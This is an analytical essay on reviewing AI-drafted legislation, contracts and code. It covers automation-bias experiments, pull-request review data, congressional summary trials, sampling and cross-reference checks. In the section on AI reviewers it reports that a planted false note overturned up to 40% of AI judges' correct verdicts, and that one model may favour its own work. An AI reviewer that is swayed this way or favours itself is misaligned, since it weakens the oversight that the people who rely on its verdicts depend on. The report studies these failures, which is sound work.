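The kind of help people get from software matters a good deal. Worledge and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people accepted more of the software's wrong answers when it explained its reasoning. Explanations that point to evidence the user can check seem to make people accept fewer. In another experiment they cite, 206 law students worked with legal complaints, and AI highlighting of the important passages cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone made the students neither faster nor better.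 This is discouraging for boards, which mostly get summaries.

Sources also help with invented material. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested a legal AI tool that looks up real sources before it answers. The tool did not add invented material to law students' work, though the students were writing, not checking someone else's text.

Looking at the case before seeing the machine's answer also seems to help. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI when its recommendation comes first, and make better decisions when they form their own view and then use the AI to test it. A lawyer could mark up a contract before opening the software's list of problems. This takes longer than reading the list, so busy reviewers are likely to stop doing it unless someone requires it.

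In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to the flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds. The £0.75 bonus in the emissions experiment had no effect, so having to explain a decision may matter more than a small payment, but the tasks were too different for a close comparison. Few approvers have to explain individual clauses to anyone, and legislators almost never do.

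Warning people about AI errors has modest effects. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and does poorly at complex math. The students checked its summaries significantly more often but didn't check its math much more often. Some said they trusted AI with math, and others blamed the time limit.

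Finding fabricated citations firsthand may prompt people to check more than warnings do. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students to rate how often they check AI citations on a five-point scale. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But the causation could easily be reversed, because students who check citations are more likely to discover fake ones. The survey also relied on volunteers reporting their own habits.

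Training can change which tasks people give AI. In the Pakistani experiment, judges with training designed for JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those with general technology training. They also shifted toward improving and summarizing text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. This shift may prevent more errors than telling people to be careful.

Two other remedies have side effects. One is for software to stay silent when it is unsure. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), this helped clinicians overall but led to more misses. Contract reviewers might make the same mistake if they took silence to mean that the text was sound. The other remedy is to label AI-written text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes German experiments in which evaluators rated identical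 academic texts lower when they believed that AI had written them. A label would make reviewers more suspicious of the whole draft, so they would reject more of it without necessarily getting better at telling sound text from defective text.

### Europe's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them, stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and decide to ignore or override it. The list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, but not tools for drafting bills or contracts, so most of the approvers discussed here fall outside the rule even in Europe.

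*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) treats the awareness provision in Article 14 as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. The provision is fairly weak if it only raises awareness. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions didn't prevent the bias, and a specific warning about math mostly failed to make the Boston students check the math. Article 14's requirement that people be able to interpret the output is more useful, because it could push developers to include quotations and links that a judge can verify in seconds.

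In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued from the evidence that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Worse, he thinks, the requirement makes a flawed system look safe, and lets agencies adopt it and then blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. In the private sector, the signatures of Cigna's doctors made an algorithm's denials look like medical decisions.

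Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. This is a better standard than Article 14's awareness requirement, and it is less pessimistic about human oversight than it sounds. Most of the evidence available in 2022 came from algorithms whose scores or predictions people couldn't easily check. The Los Angeles assistant gives quotations that users can check, and they caught most of its mistakes.

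The Los Angeles study also comes close to the evidence Green asks for. The researchers built a set of cases with known defects and measured whether people with the tool caught more of them. They call it a proof of concept and want to repeat it under more realistic court conditions before anyone relies on it. A legislature or law firm could run the same kind of test on old bills or contracts whose mistakes are now known. The retail glitch in the 2017 tax act would be a good test case.

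## What happened to review when AI sped up software writing

Legislatures and boards are only starting to receive AI-drafted text in quantity, but software teams have dealt with AI-written code for longer and keep much better records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can check before someone merges it. Websites such as GitHub log who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote and when they approved it. Much like a director or a judge, a reviewer can let the text take effect by approving it, without having to read it first.

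### A company that tripled its output

The fullest record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged by using AI. The company did not limit their use of AI tools. It reached the target in April 2026, and by then it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

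The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests on average, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, and the median reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these silent approvals as before.

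Reviewers didn't do less, although these percentages make it look that way. The table applies the percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 that replaced them, assuming the starting percentages describe early 2025.

| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
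| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each one commented on about the same number. According to He and colleagues, the median reviewer still commented in around three reviews a month. Only 26 of the 210 extra pull requests got a written comment from a person. This is good evidence that careful human review grows with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the amount of text.

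The company also didn't get faster at careful review. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests whose review included comments took at least 63 hours from first draft to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Company-wide waiting times fell, but because more pull requests bypassed the review queue. Late in the period, the company began sending some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

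### What merge and revert rates can show

If reviewers had started approving bad code, more mistakes should have turned up later. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes that cause trouble, fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the following week, developers opened more bug fixes than after other pull requests, but they also opened more new features by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

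The paper describes the merge rate as "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. If reviewers had started approving everything, the rate should have risen. But developers may have abandoned more pull requests because AI made them easier to open, which would lower the rate. The merge rate is also weak evidence of quality once much of the reviewing is automatic.

He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. A change is reverted only when somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change, so reverts miss many defects and outages, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also shrink simply because new pull requests pile up faster than people discover old mistakes. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and it may have labeled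 safer ones more often.

The study also provides limited evidence about cause. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues who hadn't yet started. Depending on the method, starting to use AI raised output by 14% to 42% on average. The review figures have no such comparison because the whole company forms a single trend, and the researchers present them only as a description. The company was also counting merged pull requests, which gave reviewers a reason to approve.

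### Review in public repositories

Review rates held up better in public repositories (shared stores of a project's code). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 of them, mostly belonging to AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed between early 2024 and June 2026. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the average is weighted by team size instead of by number of pull requests.

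The human review rate was much lower for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% by 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the rate fell only to about 40%, so much of the drop comes from newer projects.

Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, mostly because pull requests got longer. Among reviewed pull requests without detected AI, the average length rose from about 350 lines in January 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. More code should attract more comments, so this still suggests a decline in attention, but a much smaller one than the drop in comments per line implies. Bodkin and colleagues can only detect AI use that leaves a trace, so the group without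 detected AI surely includes some AI-written code.

Other GitHub data suggest the opposite. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. Developers seem to have merged AI code without review at first and later decided to check it.

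Results like this depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The same question will come up in Congress, where a staffer who prompts a chatbot and reads the result could claim to be either the drafter or the reviewer.

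### Collapse or rationing

By April 2026, 79% of the company's pull requests had no written comment from any person, which might suggest that review had collapsed. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show this. Many programmers also describe cursory review. In the thousands of blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, one writer said that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review every couple of weeks is "skimming, not reading". Another warned that human review "becomes performative" without an automated first check. The researchers treat this material as argument rather than a record of what happens, because some of the writers sell review software and others may have used AI to write their posts.

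Another possible explanation is that the company used its reviewers' limited attention sensibly. A senior engineer adds very little by spending 20 minutes on a typo fix. The number of reviews with comments went up, an AI tool looked at most pull requests, and the share of reverts didn't rise. One programmer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the goal "isn't to put human eyes on all the code" but to direct attention to where it matters. An engineer interviewed for Stolze and Strässle's *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that nobody may need to understand a short-lived prototype, but people must understand every statement in a change to a live database.

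Rationing review is defensible only if people kept reviewing the risky pull requests. AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so reviewers weren't simply neglecting AI code. Finding out whether they were neglecting risky code would require rating the risk of each pull request and comparing the reviewed ones with the skipped ones.

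### Why approval rates can't settle it

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that individual reviewers changed their behavior. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which the reviewer asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments became fewer and shorter as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories didn't rise over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern but uses the same data, so it isn't separate confirmation.

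Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the code for good reasons would have kept inspecting it as closely. This isn't very convincing, since reviewers write fewer comments when there is less to complain about, and it makes sense to check a reliable author less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

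A hypothetical example shows why quality matters so much. If reviewers never object to sound code, the share of pull requests they send back is the share that are defective times the chance of catching a defect.

| | Defective | Caught | Sent back | Defects missed per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 14% | 80% | 11.2% | 2.8 |
| Later, if the code improved | 7% | 80% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
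| Later, if checking got worse | 14% | 40% | 5.6% | 8.4 |

The bottom two rows fit the observed fall equally well, but six times as many defects get through in one as in the other. The reviewer's score on the discrimination test stays at 0.8 if the code improved and falls to 0.4 if checking got worse. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about the code itself.

### Testing the reviewers

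In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests that had introduced confirmed bugs into real projects. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time in public projects. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after merging, which had got past whatever review the code received. That is a strong argument for adding AI review to human review, but a weaker one for replacing human review, because the same tool missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging. Scores also dropped sharply on one large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed information that wasn't in the pull request. The software company's records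 end in April 2026, before the best of these models came out, so its AI reviewers were probably worse than the top score suggests.

Yang and colleagues tested only pull requests with known bugs, so their results can't show how often an AI reviewer objects to good code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 65 defects in scientific software and mixed in 69 sound changes. Automated checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the other 47 reached an AI reviewer. The model that caught the most stopped 46 of them, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. Its discrimination, the share of defects caught minus the share of sound changes rejected, was only about 0.40. A reviewer that caught 31 defects and rejected no sound changes would score 0.66. The researchers still chose the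 stricter model, which is sensible when a wrongly rejected change only has to go through another review.

A software company could run the same test on its human reviewers. It would plant defects in some pull requests, count how many of the defects reviewers caught, and block the rest before they did harm. About 20 planted defects in each group would usually be enough to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 40% one. A company that had started this before adopting AI would now know whether its reviewers had got worse or its code had got better.

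Companies could also trace later bugs back to the pull requests that caused them, as Yang et al. did, and check what sort of review each had received. This wasn't possible for He et al., who didn't have the company's bug tracker. The comparison would need care because reviewers probably comment more on difficult changes, so the pull requests they examined most closely could easily have the most bugs.

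### How far this carries over to law

Software has a big advantage over legal text because people can run it. Teams run automated tests on every pull request, and two engineers interviewed by Stolze and Strässle described systems that automatically reject code that breaks one of the team's written rules. Much of the company's unreviewed code may therefore have gone through real checks. The House drafting office's comparison software does something similar by returning an error when it can't place an amendment in existing law, but no program can test how a court will interpret an indemnity clause.

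Tests have limits in software too. Nearly three quarters of the planted defects got past the automated checks. Another of the interviewed engineers described AI code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A contract clause that nobody at the company understands is worse, because nobody has even confirmed that it works.

Mistakes are also much easier to undo in code than in law. A developer can often reverse a bad change within hours, while Congress took 27 months to correct the retail glitch in the 2017 tax act. If a mistake does the same harm every day, 27 months of it does about 800 times as much damage as one day. A rate of missed errors that is tolerable in software could therefore be disastrous in a tax code. Some software defects, such as security holes, can also go unnoticed for years, but most legal defects are of this kind, because nothing visibly breaks until someone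 has a reason to argue about the clause.

Slow discovery would also make a collapse of review harder to detect. The researchers at the software company could look for repairs within 7 or 14 days. For statutes or long-term contracts, the equivalent check might take a decade, and the approvers would have moved on by then.

Pull requests are also small, and each gets its own decision. A reviewer can reject one without holding up the other 300, whereas a member of Congress who dislikes a clause often has to vote against the whole bill. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that required looking beyond the changed lines. Omnibus bills are large and varied too, and their errors can also require looking beyond the changed text. However, limited floor time keeps Congress from tripling the number of bills it votes on, the way the company tripled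 its pull requests.

Law's main advantage over software is that it has opponents, such as the other side's lawyers in a merger or the minority party in Congress. A pull request's reviewers are usually the author's colleagues, who want the product to ship, and at this company they had a target for merging more. Software's nearest equivalent to an opponent is an attacker, who looks for flaws after release and has no reason to report them.

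So legal texts with motivated opponents may hold up better than the company's code did. The software record is more worrying for texts that nobody has a reason to read critically, such as an unopposed court order, a form contract or a technical section that both parties support. These are riskier than the company's unreviewed pull requests, because nobody can test them by running them first and mistakes are much harder to undo.

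## Ways to review a text that cannot be read in full

Lawyers can check a long text without reading all of it, although they can't run a merger agreement the way programmers run code. Somebody can summarize the text, software can compare it with existing law or look for broken references, an AI model can search it for problems, and counsel can read a chosen part. Approvers can also refuse to accept more text than their readers can handle. Under the fourth premise, people defer to such aids, but the Los Angeles experiment showed that deferring to an accurate aid can produce better results than working alone, so it matters a good deal which defects each aid can find.

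### Summaries

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov. *Mix and Match*, an issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, reports that the twelve analysts who do this work can't keep up, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. The Service tested whether AI could help by having six language models write about 3,000 summaries of roughly 1,000 bills. Newlen (2026), the acting Librarian of Congress, reported to the Senate in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* that staff found fewer than 3% of the summaries acceptable.

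The standards were accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and a summary had to be good enough to publish. Karen Donfried, the Service's director, told a House committee in June 2026 that a bill summary also has to explain how the bill would change the law. A model can't do that well unless it also has the statute the bill amends.

Neither official named the six models. Donfried said they were free versions of popular products, and her written testimony dated the tests to fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that testing lasted two years. The 2024 date fits Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024), which reports that the Service was already working on five models that March. If the 2024 date is right, even the newest model in the trial was almost two years old when Donfried described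 the result. AI code reviewers improved a great deal in five months, so a result that old is weak evidence about current models.

The 3% figure is also hard to interpret for someone who wants summaries to help with review, not to publish. Staff may have rejected some summaries for padding or loaded wording even though those summaries would have alerted a member to a bad clause. The officials did not break the figure down by standard or say how many first drafts by human analysts would pass without editing. The trial is good evidence that the Service was right not to publish the unedited output of 2024's free chatbots.

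In fiscal 2027, which began this October, the Service plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1, a company that sells legislative data, says the evaluation will last 12 months. The Service has asked for $1.6 million a year to hire five data scientists and AI developers and pay for better, confidential models. The Library of Congress wants roughly $5 million more for a platform where it could train a model on legislative data. Newlen warned that the Service's plan for using AI would probably become obsolete if it couldn't start this year. The House's spending bill mostly leaves out investments of this kind, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*.

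Approvers would learn more from the comparison if it included bills whose faults are now known. For example, the Service could give each tool the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and check whether the summary includes the ban on state AI laws that Marjorie Taylor Greene says she missed.

Even an excellent summary leaves things out. An approver can learn from it what a bill is for, who pays and who benefits, which is enough to catch a policy the approver opposes. The summary is much less likely to include the fact that "state" means only the 50 states, because that looks like a minor detail, even though it could exclude applicants in Washington DC from a grant.

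### Summaries from the drafter

Approvers often get their summary from whoever wrote the text, which is weaker evidence than a summary by someone else. Suppose one contract in ten hides a clause that the approver would object to. An independent lawyer's summary mentions such a clause 80% of the time, so if it mentions none, the chance that the contract contains one falls from 10% to about 2%. A drafter who hid the clause on purpose might mention it 5% of the time, so if that drafter's summary mentions none, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

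Even an honest drafter's summary can mislead, because it describes what the drafter meant to write. This is why the official explanation of the 2017 tax act did not reveal the retail glitch. AI drafting could make such mismatches more common. If a staffer asks a chatbot for a bill that gives grants to states and then asks for a summary, the chatbot may repeat the request in the summary whether or not the bill carries it out. The summary might also go unchecked, as when Luna's office filed one that began "Claude responded:".

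A drafter's summary is more useful for checking the text than for replacing it. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Someone has to read both to find the disagreements, though a model could do a first pass and list the places where they seem to differ.

### Comparison with existing law

Many federal bills consist largely of instructions for editing existing statutes, such as striking "or" at the end of one paragraph and adding another paragraph after it. The House's Comparative Print Suite carries out these instructions and shows how the law would read afterward. To do that, it has to identify the law being amended, find the right paragraph in the US Code or a compilation of statutes, and locate the words to change.

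When the software couldn't work out a change, it returned an error and prompted users to verify the change themselves, as Charlotte Lee, one of its designers, recalled at a House hearing in 2026. The prompt is useful because it sends a person to the few changes the software couldn't resolve. It may also reveal a defect in the bill, since the software can fail when the bill strikes words the statute doesn't contain.

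Every House staffer can use the suite to compare two versions of a bill, according to the Office of the Clerk (2026), which runs it. Staff must take an online course before they can use it to see how a bill changes current law, and a little over 400 House staff have that access. More than 70 Senate staff also have it, through a pilot that began in 2025.

The simpler tool, which compares versions, might have prevented a mistake in 2005, when a clerk sent the House a budget bill with 36 months where the Senate had passed 13. Any comparison of the two texts would have marked the number. Comparison also cuts the reading when leaders change a bill at the last minute. At the checking speed assumed earlier, one person would need about 67 hours for the 1,037 pages that the House passed in May 2025, but someone who had already checked the previous version would need under three hours for the 42 pages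 that changed. The House voted about eight hours after the text was ready, so a committee's staff could have checked the changes overnight.

But the suite can only show how a bill changes existing text, and many important provisions don't change any. A clause that begins "notwithstanding any other provision of law" can override dozens of statutes without altering a word of them, and a new program has no older version to compare it with. A change to one section can also affect others that refer to it. The retail glitch would probably have gone unnoticed too, because the software would have applied the faulty instructions as written, and a reader would have caught it only by looking for the 15-year period and not finding it.

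The Clerk's report cites positive user feedback and minimal requests for support, but it gives no error rate. The important figure would be how often the software makes a wrong change without flagging it for verification, since users have little reason to check unflagged changes.

The Research Service has a related tool, the Text Analysis Program, which finds bills with similar wording, including bills from earlier Congresses. It could help a great deal with omnibus bills, which often absorb text that a committee has already studied, because a reviewer could skim the familiar parts and concentrate on the new ones. But the earlier bill may never have had a proper review, and a section that closely matches an older one may differ by one crucial word, so the reviewer still needs to compare the two. A small number of House staff are now trying the program. The Library doesn't consider it authoritative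 enough to release to the public, while First Branch Forecast argues that users could judge a match for themselves if the program showed a confidence level.

### Definitions as a graph

Software can also check whether a text is consistent without using any knowledge of its subject. For example, it can build a directed graph of the defined terms in a contract, with an arrow from one term to another whenever the first term's definition uses the second. If following the arrows from a term leads back to that term, its definition is circular.

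A loan agreement might define "Permitted Debt" as any debt that isn't Restricted Debt and, a hundred pages later, "Restricted Debt" as any debt that isn't Permitted Debt. Each definition looks normal alone, but together they don't settle what the borrower may borrow. A program can find this loop by starting at one term, following references to the other terms used in its definition, and keeping a list of the terms on its current path. If it reaches a term already on the list, it reports a loop. When a path runs out, it backs up and tries the next reference, and it never rechecks a term it has finished with. It follows each reference only once, so checking several hundred definitions takes a fraction of a second.

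Someone still has to look at each loop, because some are harmless. For example, a contract can define "Subsidiary" as any company that the parent or another Subsidiary controls. The definition refers to itself, but a reader can apply it by starting with the parent and working downward.

The same approach finds undefined terms, terms defined twice, and references to sections that don't exist. A check for duplicates would have caught the three sections numbered 1563 in the Affordable Care Act. The graph also shows which definitions affect the most clauses, and those are the ones to read first.

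Software that lists cross-references may help most when a text is split among several readers. A 900-clause agreement has 404,550 pairs of clauses, too many to compare. If each clause refers to three others on average, only about 2,700 pairs, under 1%, are explicitly linked. The software can list them all, so a reader can see, for example, that Section 9.4 takes away most of what an earlier clause gave. The list won't include conflicts between clauses that don't refer to each other.

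These checks work better on contracts than on statutes. Contract drafters usually capitalize defined terms, which makes them easy to find. A statute may define an ordinary lowercase word such as "state", so the software has to determine whether each use has the defined meaning. More importantly, the graph would not reveal a problem with a definition of "state" that leaves out Washington DC, because the definition is consistent.

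### AI reviewers

Unlike these programs, an AI model can also comment on what a clause does. The best legal test so far is Worledge and colleagues' Los Angeles study of default judgments, in which law students with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those working alone.

The assistant did well partly because the team split each legal requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, instead of asking whether a case was acceptable overall. For each question, the software retrieved the four or ten most relevant pages, and the model answered using passages it picked from them. If the retrieval step skips an important page, the model answers without it, though this rarely happened in the 20 cases the team used for development. The team tested the assistant on 168 other cases.

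Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. On the debtor's address, students alone were right 85% of the time, the assistant alone 89%, and the two together 92%. The differences between the pair and the assistant alone were small and could be due to chance. But if students had deferred to the assistant, the pair would have scored the same as the assistant alone, so the students seem to have corrected some of its errors. Students' objections were also more reliable with the assistant. When they rejected a case over the last payment date, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and 41% without it.

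The number of cases is a bigger difficulty than deference. The researchers audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% should never have been granted, 10% were for too much money and 32% needed corrections before being granted. The research assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes auditing each case. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so reviewing them all that carefully would take about 7,000 hours, compared with the 2,000 it spends now at four minutes each. If the AI assistant saved a quarter of the longer time, the court would still need about 5,200 hours. The court could make better use of its present hours, but it would still have to hire people or accept a shallower check than the audit's.

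The audit also shows how hard it is to decide who is right. The research assistants had written instructions and were checking facts, yet two of them disagreed about the last payment date in 12% of cases. The team had three people review every case and used the majority answer. Judging whether an indemnity clause is reasonable would surely produce more disagreement, so a test of AI reviewers on merger agreements would be harder to run and less conclusive.

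Another drawback Worledge and colleagues mention is that software can make legal rules harder to change. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay evidence. Once the current approach is built into an assistant, someone has to rewrite and retest the assistant before the judges can switch.

### When the drafter and the reviewer make the same mistakes

A second reader is useful because they are likely to notice things the first one missed. This is less likely when a model reviews a text drafted by a similar model. If the drafting model treats a tax credit and a deduction as interchangeable, a reviewing model trained on much the same material may miss the error.

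Let m be the share of ordinary errors that a reviewer misses, and s the share of the drafter's errors that come from a misconception the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of the shared errors, so the share it misses in total is

s + (1 − s) × m

Adding reviewers of the same kind reduces only the second part. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of ordinary errors and that the reviewers' misses are otherwise unrelated.

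| Reviewers | Errors missed per 100, none shared | Errors missed per 100, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 31 |

If AI reviewers and the drafter share no errors, a third reviewer seems to add useful protection for little effort. But if the reviewers all share 30% of the drafter's errors, at least 30% will remain however many reviewers are added. Three approvals from AI reviewers may therefore be worth little more than one, even though they look much more reassuring on file.

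The 30% figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for legal drafting. An office could estimate it by giving the reviewing model a mix of errors made by people and by the drafting model. If the reviewing model misses far more of the drafting model's errors, the two models share a lot of mistakes. Using a reviewing model from a different company probably helps, though all the large models learn from much of the same public text. People share misconceptions too. The lawyers who kept copying the equal-ranking clause into government bonds had all learned from the same forms.

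AI reviewers are also open to suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a false note saying an expert had already checked the work overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct verdicts. One model was harder to sway than another on tasks it had carried out itself, which they think may reflect a preference for its own work. An office that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it the text without the drafter's explanation or anyone else's opinion, and preferably without saying who wrote it.

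### Triage and sampling

Reviewers who cannot read everything have to choose what to read. The Research Service already puts bills that are heading to the House floor first, and Donfried thinks AI could identify them for the analysts, according to the Committee on House Administration. This is a sensible way to divide 12 people's time among the more than 14,000 bills that FedScoop reports members have introduced this Congress. Most of the missing summaries are for bills that never reach the floor, so the backlog does less harm than its size suggests. Choosing among bills doesn't help with an omnibus, which puts everything in a single bill, so reviewers have to choose among its clauses instead.

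Suppose a contract has 300 clauses of ordinary length. Checking them all would take about 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier, but counsel has a little under five hours, enough for 100 clauses. Counsel reads the 40 that look riskiest and a random 60 of the other 260.

Risky clauses are often easy to recognize because they involve large sums, apply to past events, override other rules, benefit one identifiable person or have changed since the last draft. Ranking clauses by these features would have put the senators' payout clause near the top, since it gave a small group at least $500,000 for past searches. It would not have caught the retail glitch, which was caused by missing words.

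Counsel reads the 60 random clauses and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of the 260 clauses were defective, a random sample of 60 would contain no defects only about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). Counsel can therefore be roughly 95% confident that at most 5% of the clauses, or 13, are defective. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size (3 ÷ 60 = 5%). The rule assumes a very large pile, and counsel has read almost a quarter of this one, so the exact limit is 11 clauses.

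A clean sample is less reassuring than it seems, since 11 bad clauses is a lot for one contract. The estimate also assumes that counsel notices every defect in the clauses they read. If counsel misses 30%, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7%, or around 19 clauses.

Sampling also does badly against a single clause that somebody planted.

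| Defective clauses among the 260 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 11 | 95% |

A random sample would have to cover 247 of the 260 clauses to have a 95% chance of including one planted clause. Random sampling can show whether a draft is generally careless, but catching a planted clause depends mostly on which 40 clauses counsel chooses. If t is the chance that the planted clause is among those 40, counsel reads it with probability t + (1 − t) × 0.23. If t is 80%, counsel reads the clause 85% of the time and notices it about 59% of the time, after allowing for the same 30% of misses. If the person who planted it knows how counsel ranks clauses and writes it to look dull, t could be near zero, and counsel would notice it only about 16% of the time.

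So counsel shouldn't tell the other side how the ranking works. The random sample is harder to evade, because nobody can know in advance which clauses it will include. It also tests the ranking, since a serious defect in the sample means the ranking missed it.

Counsel should decide before starting what to do if the sample contains a defect. One bad clause in a sample of 60 suggests about four in the full 260, and there could easily be more. Counsel could read the remaining 200 or send the whole draft back for the drafter to check. Sending it back is often better because the work returns to the person who may have skipped it. Drafters who expect this have a good reason to read an AI draft before forwarding it.

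The 100 clauses counsel reads contain only 11% of all the pairs of clauses in the contract, so counsel misses most conflicts between clauses. Running the structural checks first helps, because counsel can then read linked clauses together.

### Limits on what approvers accept

An approver who can't review more text can reduce the amount that needs review, allow more time after approval for problems to appear, or make mistakes easier to fix. Legislatures can do part of this with a waiting period before the vote or a rule against combining subjects in one bill. Other limits could also work for boards and courts, but each has a drawback.

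The most direct method is to cap the length of the text. The federal appeals courts generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, which takes about four and a half hours to check closely. A legislature could base its cap on how much its staff can check. If ten people can each spend three eight-hour days on a bill, they can check about 690,000 words, or some 3,700 printed pages. That cap would have allowed almost any bill but blocked the 5,593-page bill of December 2020.

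The main drawback of a length cap is that drafters move text elsewhere. A contract can refer to a policy document on a website, and a short statute can leave the details to an agency, whose rules legislators never vote on. Drafters also pack more meaning into fewer words, which makes each word slower to check. A cap also makes some legislative bargains harder, including harmless ones like the Smithsonian museums, because a bill has less room for everyone's project. A majority could also waive the cap for the bills that matter most, as the US House does with its 72-hour rule.

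Another option is to require that a named person read each part. The record would show that, say, one staffer read the tax sections and another read the health sections. This reveals parts that nobody has read, which is useful when each person assumes that somebody else did the reading, as with GMAC's foreclosure affidavits. It also gives the approver someone to ask. Being named may make readers more careful, since students in the flight simulation made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their decisions.

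Having readers each sign for a part of the text takes many hours, about 61 for a 940-page bill. People will sign for parts they haven't read if they lack time, as Jeffrey Stephan did with foreclosure affidavits at GMAC Mortgage. The approver can make false signing harder by asking each reader about the content of their part, such as who would be worse off under it and which existing rule it changes. A chatbot could answer these questions too, so the approver would have to ask some in person. Readers who fear blame may also protect themselves with long lists of trivial concerns, which the approver then has to read.

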